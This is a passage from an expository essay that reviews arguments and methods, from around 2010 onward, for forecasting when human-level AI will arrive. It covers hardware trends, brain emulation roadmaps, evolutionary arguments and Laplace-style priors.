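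All this assumes that the trend continues. Moravec noted that engineers had predicted its end in the mid-1970s, when chip features were approaching three micrometres, and that progress had then sped up. Some of the warnings were right, in that processors stopped getting much faster at sequential work in about 2004, and manufacturers turned to chips that do many things at once. But computing per dollar kept improving. Grace (2015), a researcher at AI Impacts, compared current prices with Moravec's graph and found that computing cost about three times what the graph implied, a small error for a seventeen-year projection of something that changes so fast.

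### Hardware without software

Moravec's doctoral adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, thought the computers of the 1970s were already powerful enough for human-level AI. Moravec recalled him joking that the field needed "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins". If McCarthy was right, a graph of computer prices can't be used to predict when human-level AI will arrive, because its arrival depends on new ideas.

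The Singularity Institute's view was closer to McCarthy's than to Kurzweil's. When an interviewer asked Yudkowsky how he differed from Kurzweil, he answered that AI is a software problem and that Moore's law cannot be used to predict when it will arrive. The threshold that mattered to him was AI software becoming able to improve itself substantially. He thought nobody could know whether that threshold was near or far, because nobody had a graph of progress towards it or knew where it lay.

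He gave a fuller argument in his 2021 essay against naming years. The date of human-level AI depends on how much computing power is available, how much researchers know about building minds, and how much computing power they would need at each level of knowledge. Only the first can be plotted on a graph. The second is hard to measure, and almost nothing is known about the third. The human brain shows that a certain amount of computing power is enough for one design, but a better design might need much less, and researchers who don't understand what they are building might need much more.

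By 2015 there was some evidence for this view. Luke Muehlhauser, who had moved from MIRI to the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, reviewed the forecasts in 2016. He reported that, by Moravec's method, computing power equal to a human brain could already be rented for about $3 an hour, but nobody knew what program to run on it. Similarly, he wrote, computers had probably matched a honeybee's brain for quite a while, but engineers still couldn't build a tiny robot that survives outdoors, finds its own energy and helps to build a home. Some forecasters added a few years to their hardware dates to allow for software, but every allowance he had seen looked like a guess. He placed very little weight on the method.

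Vinge came to take the software problem more seriously too. In 1993 he already expected many false starts in writing the software, so that thinking machines would arrive only after computers were substantially more powerful than brains. In comments he added in 2003 to a reprint of *Technological Singularity* (1993), he called software the strongest argument against the Singularity, because people might build the hardware and never manage to organise its parts into a superhuman mind. He proposed a half-joking law that the effectiveness of software grows only with the logarithm of the power of the hardware. Under that law, each doubling of computing power adds the same small amount, so exponential progress in chips produces only steady progress in what computers can do. Even so, he still thought his range of 2005 to 2030 was reasonable.

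Kurzweil's reply was that knowledge of the brain was growing exponentially as well, which Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, disputed. AI Impacts found a gap in this reply. Kurzweil argued that the software would develop fast, but did not work out how many years it would take, so he had not shown that it would be ready when the hardware was. (Whole brain emulation would avoid part of the problem by copying the software from a brain.)

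### What cheap computing buys

The software objection is weaker if faster computers also make software easier to write. Moravec thought they did, and cited the history of AI as evidence. From 1960 to 1990, he wrote, computers in general became a hundred thousand times as powerful, but a typical AI program still ran at about a million instructions per second, because laboratories bought cheaper machines instead of faster ones. He thought this explained much of the field's slow progress. After 1990 the power available to AI programs doubled every year, and programs began to read text, recognise speech and drive across the country.

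His examples also show how the extra power helped. In the late 1980s, programs that read printed text relied on hand-designed detectors for parts of letters. On computers ten times as fast, programs could learn unusual typefaces from examples. Sphinx II, a speech recogniser that Carnegie Mellon researchers demonstrated in 1992, learned from hundreds of hours of recordings by volunteers. With enough computing power, researchers can replace some of their own design work with data. They can also run more experiments and use cruder methods, such as searching through huge numbers of possibilities.

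Robin Hanson doubted that hardware determined the pace of AI progress. In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, Hanson (1998) argued that if progress depended on the speed of the typical researcher's computer, the sensible policy would be to fire most researchers and buy supercomputers for the rest. Moravec answered with a small model in which a thousand researchers with ordinary machines would have enough computing power for human-level AI in year 20. Ten researchers with machines a hundred times as powerful would have enough in year 14, but he doubted that ten people could do all the necessary trial and error by then. So even Moravec thought that progress required much human work as well as hardware. Hanson pointed out that the model did not include the number of trials needed, and without that number it could not give a date.

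### The evidence from chess

Software improves too, sometimes faster than hardware. In a 2013 essay for MIRI, Muehlhauser compared Deep Blue, which needed about 1.5 trillion instructions per second to play at Kasparov's level in 1997, with Deep Junior, which needed only 15 billion in 2003. The software became a hundred times as efficient in six years, while hardware that doubles every 18 months improves sixteenfold in that time. He also cited a production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 and took about a minute in 2003. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000, and better algorithms for about 43,000.

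These gains make it harder to extrapolate from hardware, because a forecaster who tracks only the price of computing misses a large part of the progress. They are also hard to predict. Muehlhauser recalled that the mathematician David Hilbert, lecturing in the early 1920s, expected everyone in the room to live to see a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, some to see a proof of Fermat's last theorem, and none to see a proof that a particular number is transcendental. The transcendence proof came within a few years, the proof of Fermat's last theorem came in 1994, and the Riemann hypothesis was still open when Muehlhauser wrote.

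Chess is the best case for extrapolation. At the 1989 World Computer Chess Championship, David Levy asked 43 participants when a program would beat the human world champion. MIRI gives the results:

| Answer | Participants |
|---|---|
| 1992–1995 | 13 |
| 1997 (correct) | 1 |
| 1998–2056 | 28 |
| Never | 1 |

Two-thirds of the chess programmers surveyed were too pessimistic about when a program would beat the world champion, although programs had been improving steadily for two decades. Of the 28 who answered 1998 or later, eleven chose 2010 or later. Kurzweil, writing in 1990, extrapolated from that steady improvement and was almost exactly right.

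The chess forecast was a success for the method, but chess has a rating scale, which let forecasters see how strong the programs were, how quickly they were improving and how far they were from the champion. General intelligence had no such scale, and Muehlhauser knew of no other measure that both progressed regularly enough to extrapolate and would show when human-level AI had arrived. Good had thought chess might be such a measure, writing in 1976 that a program of grandmaster strength would bring people "within an ace" of an ultraintelligent machine. Deep Blue surpassed grandmaster strength but could only play chess.

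Computing power also helps more with chess than with most problems. Moravec attributed the improvement in chess programs to a handful of good ideas and a ten-million-fold increase in the number of moves and replies they could examine. Hanson noted that Moravec's other examples, including speech and handwriting, came from fields that many AI researchers had avoided because they thought progress there was limited mainly by computing power. Those researchers preferred problems they thought were limited mainly by how much a program knew, and they saw no reason for progress on those problems to follow the speed of computers.

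### Computing power for training

Moravec and Kurzweil mostly estimated the computing power needed to run a mind. The leading AI systems of the 2020s also need a great deal of computing power for training, in which a program adjusts billions of internal numbers to perform better on a huge collection of examples. Moravec foresaw something like this in 1998. He imagined large factory computers, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as any that would fit in a robot, working through the training data so that the manufacturer could copy the results into many cheaper machines.

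The success of large-scale training supports his side of the argument. Hanson had doubted that faster computers would help much with problems that depend on knowledge, but programs trained on enormous amounts of text acquire a great deal of knowledge without programmers entering it by hand. The institute's emphasis on new insight probably led it to underestimate how much fairly general learning methods could improve with more computing power.

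But the importance of training also shows why the old graphs could not give a reliable date. They tracked how much computing power a fixed sum, usually $1,000, would buy, and could not show when companies would decide to spend far more. Moravec could see no reason to spend $20 million on imitating one person, but a company can sell the use of one trained system to millions of customers, which makes a far larger budget worthwhile. If computing power per dollar doubles every 18 months, a buyer who spends $1 billion instead of $1,000 gets the same computing power about thirty years sooner.

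The increase in spending had begun by the time of Muehlhauser's 2016 review. He cited Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at Berkeley, who had observed that once AI products became commercially valuable, even small improvements were worth large sums. Russell thought that industry had probably invested more in the previous five years than governments had since the field began. Muehlhauser also found it hard to tell how much of the recent progress came from hardware and how much from software, because the learning algorithms behind it happened to suit graphics chips designed for other purposes.

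Training has made computing power a better guide to progress than the institute expected, but it has not shown how much computing power human-level AI would need, which is the number Yudkowsky said was missing. A company can estimate how much it will be able to afford in three years, but it cannot turn that estimate into a date without knowing the amount needed, and that amount changes whenever somebody finds a better algorithm.

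## Did brains and evolution show that the problem could be solved soon?

Around 2010 nobody knew what program to run on a computer as powerful as a brain. Advocates who expected human-level AI this century argued that engineers might copy the program from a working brain. They also argued that if blind evolution had produced human intelligence, people who knew what they were looking for could presumably produce it too. Both arguments rest on the existence of human intelligence, so they are better evidence that human-level AI is possible than that it is near.

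### How to copy a brain

In May 2007 the Future of Humanity Institute held a two-day workshop in Oxford on whole brain emulation, with experts in neuroscience, brain scanning and computing. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, turned the results into a roadmap with three stages:

1. Scanning. Technicians preserve a brain chemically, cut it into extremely thin slices and photograph them with electron microscopes. The thinnest nerve fibres are about 50 nanometres across, so the images need to show details of about 5 nanometres.
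2. Translation. Software corrects distortions in the images, traces each nerve cell from slice to slice and finds the synapses, the junctions where one cell signals to another. It then infers from the appearance of each part how that part behaves, and stores the results in a database.
3. Simulation. A computer applies the rules by which each part changes from moment to moment, and connects the simulated brain to a simulated body and surroundings.

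Nobody would have to understand how all this activity adds up to thought. A programmer can run old software on a new computer by reproducing what the old processor and memory did, without modelling the electric currents in the chips. Similarly, Sandberg and Bostrom thought that a complete list of the brain's parts and the rules each part follows might be enough.

The comparison works only if the brain has a level of detail below which its workings don't matter. Computers have such a level because engineers design chips so that small variations in current leave the logic unchanged. In turbulent water, however, tiny eddies alter large ones, so a simulation that leaves out the tiny ones goes wrong. Sandberg and Bostrom accepted that emulation is infeasible if the brain resembles turbulent water in this respect.

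They also distinguished several standards of success for an emulation. It might show the full range of human behaviour and learning without resembling a particular person, or it might keep the memories and skills of the person whose brain was scanned. Human-level AI requires only the first. They set aside the question of whether an emulation would be conscious.

### Eleven levels of detail

Sandberg and Bostrom listed eleven levels of detail at which a brain might be emulated, from a few hundred abstract modules to quantum physics. For eight of these, they estimated how much computing power a human emulation would need and when $1 million would buy it. They projected that the computing power a dollar buys would grow tenfold every 6.4 years based on the trend for ordinary computers, or every 3.7 years based on the trend for supercomputers.

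| Level | What the model tracks | Operations per second | Year, slower trend | Year, faster trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ | 2023 | 2008 |
| 4 | Firing of single neurons and state of each synapse | 10¹⁸ | 2042 | 2019 |
| 5 | Electrical state of small compartments within neurons | 10²² | 2068 | 2033 |
| 6 | Also concentrations of signalling and other chemicals | 10²⁵ | 2087 | 2044 |
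| 7 | Also proteins and gene activity | 10²⁶ | 2093 | 2048 |
| 8 | Also states of protein complexes | 10²⁷ | 2100 | 2052 |
| 9 | Also where those complexes are in the cell | 10³⁰ | 2119 | 2063 |
| 10 | Individual molecules | 10⁴³ | 2201 | 2111 |

The level 5 estimate, for example, treats the brain's neurons as 10¹⁵ compartments, each updated 10,000 times a second with 1,000 operations per update, which gives 10²² operations per second.

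In an informal poll at the workshop, most participants thought an emulation would need level 4, 5 or 6. Two hoped a coarser level would be enough, and two suspected that the first emulations would need level 8 or 9. Levels 4 to 6 alone imply dates from 2019 to 2087. Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that if level 5 was enough, human emulation should be possible before mid-century. The faster trend easily supports this conclusion, but the slower trend supports it only for a project with $1 billion to spend, which moves the date from 2068 to 2049.

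According to *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, an online study guide to Bostrom's book, the physicist Richard Jones argued that brain emulation was infeasible because it would have to simulate individual molecules. In the table, increasing the detail from level 4 to level 10 multiplies the computing power needed by 10²⁵, which delays emulation by 92 years on the faster trend and 159 on the slower one. In Moravec's and Kurzweil's projections, a mistake about the brain added a decade or two.

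### Was emulation easier to predict than AI?

Advocates thought brains and evolution showed that the problem could be solved soon, because the goal was clear. Sandberg and Bostrom wrote that emulation seemed achievable by extending existing technology, whereas in AI nobody could clearly measure how far away success was. With emulation, for example, a microscopist can say how many cubic millimetres of brain a machine scans in a day and how many remain.

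But the dates in the table cover only computing power, the easiest part of the project to forecast. Companies would keep improving computers whether or not anybody wanted to emulate a brain. Much of the other technology the project needed had no such market, including machines to process huge numbers of tissue blocks and software to infer what a synapse does from a picture of it. Sandberg and Bostrom said these technologies were the hardest to forecast, because few researchers worked on them and there was little money to be made. When Sandberg later included these uncertainties in a simulation of when the first emulation would arrive, he got the wide spread of dates, centred on about 2075, that Shulman used against Yudkowsky.

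A clear list of steps is also more useful for setting a late date than an early one. Forecasters can use it to estimate when emulation should exist if people keep improving today's methods, but it helps much less in estimating how soon somebody might find a shortcut.

Sceptics had a simpler objection that nobody had emulated even a worm. The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists published a complete map of their connections in 1986, but more than twenty years later nobody had emulated them. Sandberg and Bostrom explained that researchers lacked detailed measurements of the neurons' electrical behaviour, probably because the cells are so small and hard to study.

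*Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* found no obstacle to attempting to emulate an invertebrate straight away, and suggested snails and fruit flies as better subjects than the worm *C. elegans*. Few people had tried, so the failure to emulate the worm does not prove that emulation is impossible, but it is a bad sign for the schedule. The worm had already been scanned and was small enough to simulate easily, so the failure lay in translating the scan into a working model, the stage for which the roadmap gave no dates.

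Brain scanning has since advanced. In October 2024 the FlyWire consortium published the wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons, and another team used it to build a simplified model that predicted which neurons take part in feeding and grooming. In April 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of one cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex. A human brain is more than a million times larger than that sample. Wiring diagrams also leave out much of what a simulation needs, such as each connection's exact strength and how that strength changes with learning.

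Computing power grew about as fast as the slower trend implied. On that trend, $1 billion would buy 10¹⁸ operations per second, enough for level 4, in 2023. Frontier, an American supercomputer that cost about $600 million, reached that speed in 2022. Sandberg and Bostrom had thought the most likely bottlenecks were computing power and funding for large scanning facilities. Computing power is no longer a bottleneck for level 4, but as of 2026 no one has emulated a mouse, let alone a person. A group at Carboncopies, a foundation that promotes brain emulation, is working on a revised roadmap.

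Emulation had a clearer goal than AI research, but AI research got much further. In 2008, Hanson guessed that emulation would come first, which now looks unlikely.

### The argument from evolution

People could also take encouragement from the evolution of brains. Hans Moravec compared AI with flight, since birds, bats and insects showed that heavy things could fly long before people built aircraft. Chalmers argued more formally that because evolution produced human intelligence by a mechanical process, people can probably produce human-level AI before long.

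The closest examination of this argument came from within the group of early AI safety advocates. In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence* (2012), Shulman and Bostrom found that the argument could mean two things. One is that a problem evolution solved cannot be extremely hard, so clever engineers should be able to solve it by some method of their own. The other is that engineers could solve it by evolution's method, breeding programs on fast computers and keeping the best ones.

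The argument from clever engineers needs evidence that engineers are good enough at finding new ideas, and evolution cannot provide it. Shulman and Bostrom added that anyone optimistic enough about engineers wouldn't need to appeal to evolution at all, since such engineers could solve even problems that were extremely hard to solve through evolution. The proposal to breed programs can at least be checked with arithmetic.

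### What would it cost to repeat evolution?

Shulman and Bostrom assumed that the hard part of intelligence lies in nervous systems, which are less than a billion years old. An engineer has no need to evolve cells or metabolism again. They then estimated how much nervous activity evolution had to work with:

- There are about 10¹⁹ insects alive at any time. At 100,000 neurons each, a generous figure, they have 10²⁴ neurons between them.
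- Counting all other animals might raise the total to 10²⁵.
- Simulating a neuron takes about 1,000 operations per second with a very simple model. Models that treat groups of neurons together might need a thousand times less, and the most detailed models about ten million times more.
- To fit a billion years into one year, the computer must run a billion times faster than life.

They put the result between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second. The upper figure follows from these inputs, but the lower one appears to be a thousand times too small, because 10²⁵ neurons at one operation per second each, sped up 10⁹ times, come to 10³⁴.

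The most powerful supercomputer of the time, Japan's K computer, performed 10¹⁶ floating-point operations per second. Shulman and Bostrom estimated that ordinary computers took 6.7 years to become ten times as powerful, and concluded that even a century of such growth would not close the gap. Closing it would take about 120 years with the corrected lower figure and nearly 190 with the upper figure.

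An engineer could produce intelligence far more efficiently than evolution did. Much of natural selection acts on traits unrelated to intelligence, as in the contest between parasites and immune systems. Evolution also keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal. It favours intelligence only where the benefit outweighs the need for more food and the slower growth, while an engineer could reward intelligence directly and set steadily harder tests. However, the programs might need a realistic world to evolve in, and simulating one would require more computation.

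Shulman and Bostrom could not say how large the savings would be, and suggested that they might be a factor of 10⁵, 10¹⁰ or 10²⁵, a range too wide to be useful. If we start from the upper figure of 10⁴⁴ and the computers of 2012, the largest saving would make the experiment possible in about 2032, and the smallest in about 2166. They doubted that the savings would be large enough for the argument to succeed.

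### Every observer's planet is a success

Both versions have a deeper problem, which is that people would find that intelligence had evolved on Earth however unlikely it was. Shulman and Bostrom asked readers to imagine that intelligence evolves on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life. Anyone who could ask the question would still find that it had evolved on their own planet. If that took so much luck, an engineer who repeated Earth's history on a computer would almost certainly fail.

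Philosophers disagree about how to reason in such cases. Suppose God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people in rooms 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand people in rooms 1 to 1,000. You learn that you are in one of the first ten rooms. How did the coin land?

Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, you reason as if you were picked at random from the people who exist. Everybody is in the first ten rooms if the coin landed heads, but only 1% of people are if it landed tails. Finding yourself in one of those rooms therefore makes heads a hundred times as likely as tails, with a probability of 100/101. Under the Self-Indication Assumption, you also favour possibilities in which more people exist. This makes tails a hundred times as likely as heads before you learn your room number. Learning that you are in one of the first ten rooms cancels that out and leaves even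 odds.

The Self-Indication Assumption strongly supports the evolutionary argument. If intelligence evolves easily, there are vastly more observers like us, so our existence is overwhelming evidence that it does. In the example above, the assumption favours easy evolution by a factor of 10¹⁰⁰⁰, which no fossil evidence could outweigh. Many people see that as a reason to distrust the assumption. On the Self-Sampling Assumption alone, the mere fact that humans evolved shows nothing about how hard it was for intelligence to evolve, so one has to look at the details of the evolutionary record.

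Shulman and Bostrom found two kinds of evidence that help get around the selection effect. The first is that some abilities evolved more than once. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike animal that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses remember, signal to one another and use tools. Crows and elephants also became clever independently of our own ancestors. The selection effect guarantees only that observers will find intelligence in their own line of descent, so getting from a simple nervous system to the level of ability seen in these other animals probably didn't take extraordinary luck.

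This evidence leaves gaps at the start and end of the evolution of human-level intelligence. All these animals inherited nervous systems that, as far as anyone knows, evolved only once. No other living species has reached the human level, though this may be because the first species to get there takes over the planet. An octopus's kind of intelligence may also be impossible to extend to a human kind, just as a chess program cannot be extended to conversation.

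The other evidence is the timing of human evolution. A step in evolution is "hard" if it would take longer on average than a planet stays habitable. The chance of completing *n* hard steps by time *t* grows roughly in proportion to *tⁿ*, so when there are many, the planets that complete them all usually do so shortly before becoming uninhabitable. Earth is about 4.5 billion years old and might have stayed habitable for another 1.1 billion. With seven hard steps, the share of successful planets that finish this early is about (4.5 ÷ 5.6)⁷, or roughly a fifth. With hundreds, it would be practically zero. The same reasoning suggests there was at most one hard step in the six million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees.

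That limits the number of hard steps, but not how hard each one was. Suppose a burglar has an hour to open several locks, and we hear only about the burglars who succeed. Those burglars will have spent about as long on a lock that normally takes a million years as on one that normally takes ten hours. So if a single step, such as the first neuron, were enormously improbable, we could not tell from the timing.

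Shulman and Bostrom concluded that the evolutionary argument should still make us more confident that human-level AI is feasible, because the evolutionary record rules out many of the ways intelligence could have been exceptionally hard to produce.

 

### The complexity brake

In October 2011 Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves attacked Kurzweil's timetable in MIT Technology Review, under the title "The Singularity Isn't Near". Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* linked the essay to that month's Singularity Summit in New York. Allen and Greaves accepted that the Singularity might happen one day, but thought it would be "a very long time coming". AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* reconstructs their case roughly as follows:

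1. Human-level AI needs software as well as hardware.
2. The software must come from a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, from duplicating a brain, or from building something equivalent from scratch.
3. Scientists are unlikely to understand the brain well enough by 2045. They have barely begun, and progress in science is irregular and does not speed up exponentially.
4. Duplicating a brain by 2045 is unlikely, because even a good scan is useless without knowing how the parts behave, and that knowledge is growing slowly too.
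5. Building an equivalent from scratch by 2045 is unlikely, because AI research is far from the goal and is not accelerating either.
6. Therefore human-level AI will not arrive by 2045.

The three claims about slow progress rested on an idea that Allen and Greaves called the "complexity brake". They argued that as scientists study a natural system more deeply, they need more specialised knowledge and their theories become more complicated, so each advance is harder than the last.

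The argument is valid in form, but its claims about speed are weak. AI Impacts pointed out that Allen and Greaves gave no measure of how far research had to go or how fast it was moving. Without one, saying that research is slow and has far to go does not show that it will not get there by 2045.

In *Kurzweil responds*, Kurzweil (2011) replied to Allen that the brain's design must be simpler than it looks. He reasoned that the genome holds far too little information to specify every connection separately, so the brain must consist largely of repeated patterns, which scientists can understand without describing each copy. This is a good reply to the suggestion that every circuit in the brain is unique. But a short description can still be very hard to find, so the size of the genome is little help in predicting whether scientists will understand the brain by 2029 or 2129.

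Allen and Greaves compared duplicating a brain to simulating a bird's flight, arguing that a complete diagram of the bird's anatomy would not be enough without knowing how everything works together. Hanson replied that a sufficiently detailed emulation of a bird's movements would fly. He said people built aeroplanes instead because, a century ago, they were much better at working out the principles of flight than at simulating birds. He argued that this doesn't mean they must understand the principles of thought before they can emulate a brain.

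Hanson was right that emulation requires no theory of thought, but it does require good models of neurons and synapses. The lack of these models has held back work on the worm, and this supports Allen and Greaves on the practical point.

### Did AI need a science of the mind?

*Existential risk from AI* quotes the most important premise in Allen and Greaves's essay, that people could not create any kind of software that would set off the Singularity without a "scientifically deep understanding of cognition." If they were right, progress in AI had to wait for progress in psychology and neuroscience.

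Evolution had already produced human minds without understanding anything, which shows that understanding is not strictly necessary. Selection effects cast doubt on how often a blind search succeeds, but a single success is enough to show this. The open question in 2011 was whether people had a search method efficient enough to use.

Machine learning turned out to be such a method for many tasks. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself. Its designers supplied the rules and a learning procedure, but no theory of how grandmasters think. AlphaZero could play only board games, so Allen and Greaves could still have said in 2017 that general intelligence was different.

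That defence is much harder to maintain for the large language models of the 2020s. Engineers choose the structure of a neural network, a program loosely inspired by connections between neurons, and train it. Nobody writes the rules that the trained system uses to answer questions, and researchers have to study it afterwards to learn how it does this. These systems converse, write software and solve difficult mathematical problems, although nobody has a settled theory of how people do any of these things.

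The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* contains a bolder version of this argument, written when the largest networks were about a thousandth the size of the human brain. On this view, the brain's complexity is no reason to expect a long wait, because a network's size and training time matter most. Once people can train a network as large as a brain for the equivalent of a human lifetime, human-level AI should be possible in principle. But nobody has shown that a brain's size and a human lifetime are the right amounts, and a network that learns less efficiently than a child might need far more of both.

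Allen and Greaves were right that hardware alone would not be enough. Researchers needed decades of trial and error to find network designs and training methods that worked, and breakthroughs came irregularly, much as the essay described. But they only had to work out how to make machines learn, which proved easier than explaining how people think. The prediction about 2045 may still come true, but the lack of a deep science of cognition is no longer a good reason to believe it.

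## Why speak of a century when the date was so uncertain?

Around 2010, nobody could predict from trends in computing power when human-level AI would arrive, and the existence of human brains showed only that such a machine was possible. Early AI safety advocates argued that people therefore knew too little to rule out its arrival before 2100. A century is long enough for an unsure forecaster to give human-level AI a substantial chance of arriving, and short enough that many children alive in 2010 will live through most of it. People who agreed about the date could still disagree about whether to start work on safety at once.

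### Fifty-six years without success

In 2012 Muehlhauser and Salamon started with the fact that researchers had been trying to build AI since the Dartmouth workshop of 1956 and had not succeeded. They compared each year to the toss of a coin, with an unknown weighting, that decides whether human-level AI arrives. By 2012 the coin had come up "no AI" 56 times in a row.

If the chance of success were 10% a year, the probability of 56 failures in a row would be 0.9⁵⁶, or about 0.3%, so the yearly chance is almost certainly not that high. At 1% a year, the probability would be 0.99⁵⁶, or 57%, and the failures would be no surprise. A chance of one in a million a year fits the record even better.

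The failures are therefore good evidence against AI arriving next year, but they hardly help a forecaster choose between a wait of two hundred years and a wait of two million. The chance of AI arriving between 2012 and 2100 is 59% if the coin has a 1% chance of producing it each year, but about 1 in 11,000 if the yearly chance is one in a million. To get a single probability from the model, a forecaster has to decide how plausible each weighting of the coin was before the first toss.

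### Laplace's rule

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed treating every possible weighting as equally plausible at the start. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, illustrated the rule with Laplace's example, in which you know nothing about the universe except that the sun has risen on each of the last *N* days. Laplace put the chance that it will rise tomorrow at (*N* + 1)/(*N* + 2). It is as if, before the first day, you had already seen one morning with a sunrise and one without.

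For AI, each year of failure plays the part of a sunrise. After *n* failures, the chance of another year without AI is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), the chance of getting through the year after that is (*n* + 2)/(*n* + 3), and so on. Multiplying these fractions together cancels nearly everything, and leaves a simple formula for the chance of no AI in the next *m* years:

(*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1)

In 2012 *n* was 56. The chance of 30 more years without AI was therefore 57/87, or 66%, so the chance of AI by 2042 was 34%. The chance of no AI in the 88 years to 2100 was 57/145, or 39%, so the chance of AI by then was 61%.

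These figures only illustrate the method, and they depend on when the count begins. It could start in 1950, when Alan Turing's paper on machine intelligence appeared. Someone who thinks few people had seriously tried to build general AI before 2008 might start that year, when the first AGI conference was held.

| Count starts in | Failures by 2012 | Chance of AI by 2042 | Chance of AI by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
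| 1950 | 62 | 32% | 58% |
| 1956 | 56 | 34% | 61% |
| 2008 | 4 | 86% | 95% |

Moving the start from 1956 to 1950 makes little difference, but the last row is absurd. Four years of failure at a new project are no reason to be 95% sure it will succeed within the century. The rule gives this answer because it begins with a 50% chance of success in the first year, and four failures are too few to correct that optimistic guess.

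### A less optimistic starting point

Davidson, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, considered this the main fault in the calculation. Applied in 1956, Laplace's rule would have given a 91% chance of human-level AI within ten years. The answer also depends on an arbitrary choice of how much time each toss represents. The ten-year figure is 83% with one toss every two years and 99% with one toss a month. This choice matters much less after a long run of failures (monthly tosses would change the 34% for 2042 to 35%), but the overly optimistic first guess still inflates the later results.

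Davidson let the forecaster choose a lower chance for the first year, based on how long comparable projects had taken. He compared human-level AI with ambitious technologies and discoveries that a serious scientific field had set out to achieve, listing 11 successes that had taken a median of 75 years. He also compared it with inventions that transformed work and society, which are rare. He settled on a first-year chance between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, with 1 in 300 as his central figure. He considered all the comparisons weak, and thought a reasonable person's estimate could differ from his by a factor of three or more.

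If the chance of AI in the first year is set at 1 in 300, the probability of no AI in the next *m* years, after *n* years without it, becomes (*n* + 299)/(*n* + *m* + 299). After the 64 years without AI up to 2020, this gives a 4% chance of AI by 2036, compared with 20% under Laplace's rule.

Calendar years may also be a poor measure of progress in AI. Muehlhauser and Salamon compared AI research to digging a ten-kilometre ditch. A man who digs 100 metres on the first day seems to need 100 days, but he will finish much sooner if twenty more diggers join him. When Davidson counted researchers' work instead of years, his central estimate for 2036 rose from 4% to 8%. When he counted growth in the computing power used for AI, it rose to 15%. Research work and computing power were both growing quickly, so each year after 2020 added more attempts at human-level AI than a year in the 1970s had.

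Finally, he combined these versions and gave a 10% initial weight to the possibility that human-level AI can never be built. His definition was demanding, requiring programs that could do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He estimated an 8% chance of human-level AI by 2036 and 20% by 2100. With less favourable inputs he got 1% and 5%, and with more favourable ones 18% and 35%. Laplace's rule in 2020 would have given 55% by 2100.

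A more careful version of the argument supports the advocates much less than the simple one does. In their favor, Davidson found that the decades of failure were not in themselves a strong reason to expect a long wait. Anyone who put the chance of AI by 2036 much below 5% had to be relying mostly on a belief that the problem would have looked centuries or millennia away even in 1956.

Davidson meant these figures as a starting point: what a person might believe after going into isolation in 1956 and hearing once a year only how much effort had gone into AI and that nobody had yet succeeded. They leave out what the programs could do. In 2021 Davidson thought this made the method overestimate the chance of general intelligence in the next few years, since existing systems were nowhere near it. He acknowledged that others considered the distance still to go and the speed of progress the most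 important evidence.

### What could change the pace

The coin model assumes that success is as likely in one year as in another, which nobody believed. Muehlhauser and Salamon listed "speed bumps" that might delay AI and "accelerators" that might bring it forward. Muehlhauser's 2013 essay for MIRI has a similar list. Progress might slow for any of these reasons:

- Computing might stop getting cheaper.
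- Researchers might have made the easy discoveries already, so that each new one takes more effort. Muehlhauser thought this was clearly true of software for handling human language, which later became the field of AI's most conspicuous successes.
- A war, natural disaster or economic breakdown might bring research to a halt.
- People might decide that they do not want machines more powerful than themselves. Chalmers and the AI theorist Marcus Hutter both considered this the likeliest obstacle.

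Other events might speed it up:

- Neuroscientists might work out how the brain produces intelligence, and programmers might copy the method.
- Drugs, links between brains and computers, or genetic selection might produce more capable scientists.
- Quantum computers might help, though probably only with particular kinds of problem.
- A dramatic demonstration might do for AI what the Sputnik satellite did for space travel in 1957, and set off a race between governments.

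In their 2012 paper, Muehlhauser and Salamon also listed cheaper hardware and faster scientific progress as factors that could speed up AI development. They warned against assuming that progress would be smooth. Someone judging by an infant's progress in calculus might predict that the child would master it in the year 3000, only for the child to learn it at seventeen.

They concluded that AI's history of failed predictions made it unreasonable to be 90% sure that human-level AI would arrive within ten years. They also thought it unreasonable to be 90% sure that it would not arrive by 2100, because programs had already passed many tests that once seemed hard, several things might speed up research, and brain emulation might be a fairly straightforward engineering project.

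They admitted that their claim of a significant probability this century "is not scientific". That was fair, because nobody had a forecasting method with a proven record over such periods. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* later examined old forecasts made ten or more years ahead, but found it difficult to learn much from them, partly because they were too vague to judge.

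The claim about 2100 is also weaker than it may sound, because it requires only a little more than a 10% chance of human-level AI this century. Davidson's central estimate of 20% is well above that. His least favourable inputs give 5%, so a sceptic could still reject the claim, but only by assuming from the start that the problem was extraordinarily hard.

### Thirty years and a hundred years

Muehlhauser went further in 2013, saying that no one could be 70% confident that human-level AI would arrive within 30 years, or 70% confident that it would take more than 100. He thought his evidence justified both limits but admitted that he had not spelled out his reasoning in detail. The coin model is one way to check them.

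Counting each year since Dartmouth as a failure gives 57 failures by 2013. Laplace's rule then gives a 34% chance of AI within 30 years and a 37% chance that it takes more than 100, both well within Muehlhauser's limits. The count would have to start in 2002 or later for the rule to exceed the 30-year limit. The lower starting chances that Davidson preferred make an early arrival even less likely. Muehlhauser therefore had good grounds for the 30-year limit, at least for anyone without special knowledge of how to build AI.

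The 100-year limit is harder to defend. Davidson's central first-year chance of 1 in 300, counting only calendar years, gives a 78% probability in 2013 that AI would take more than a century. The limit holds only if the first-year chance was at least about 1 in 177, which is towards the optimistic end of Davidson's range. Someone who chose 1 in 300 would have broken Muehlhauser's rule without claiming any unusual knowledge.

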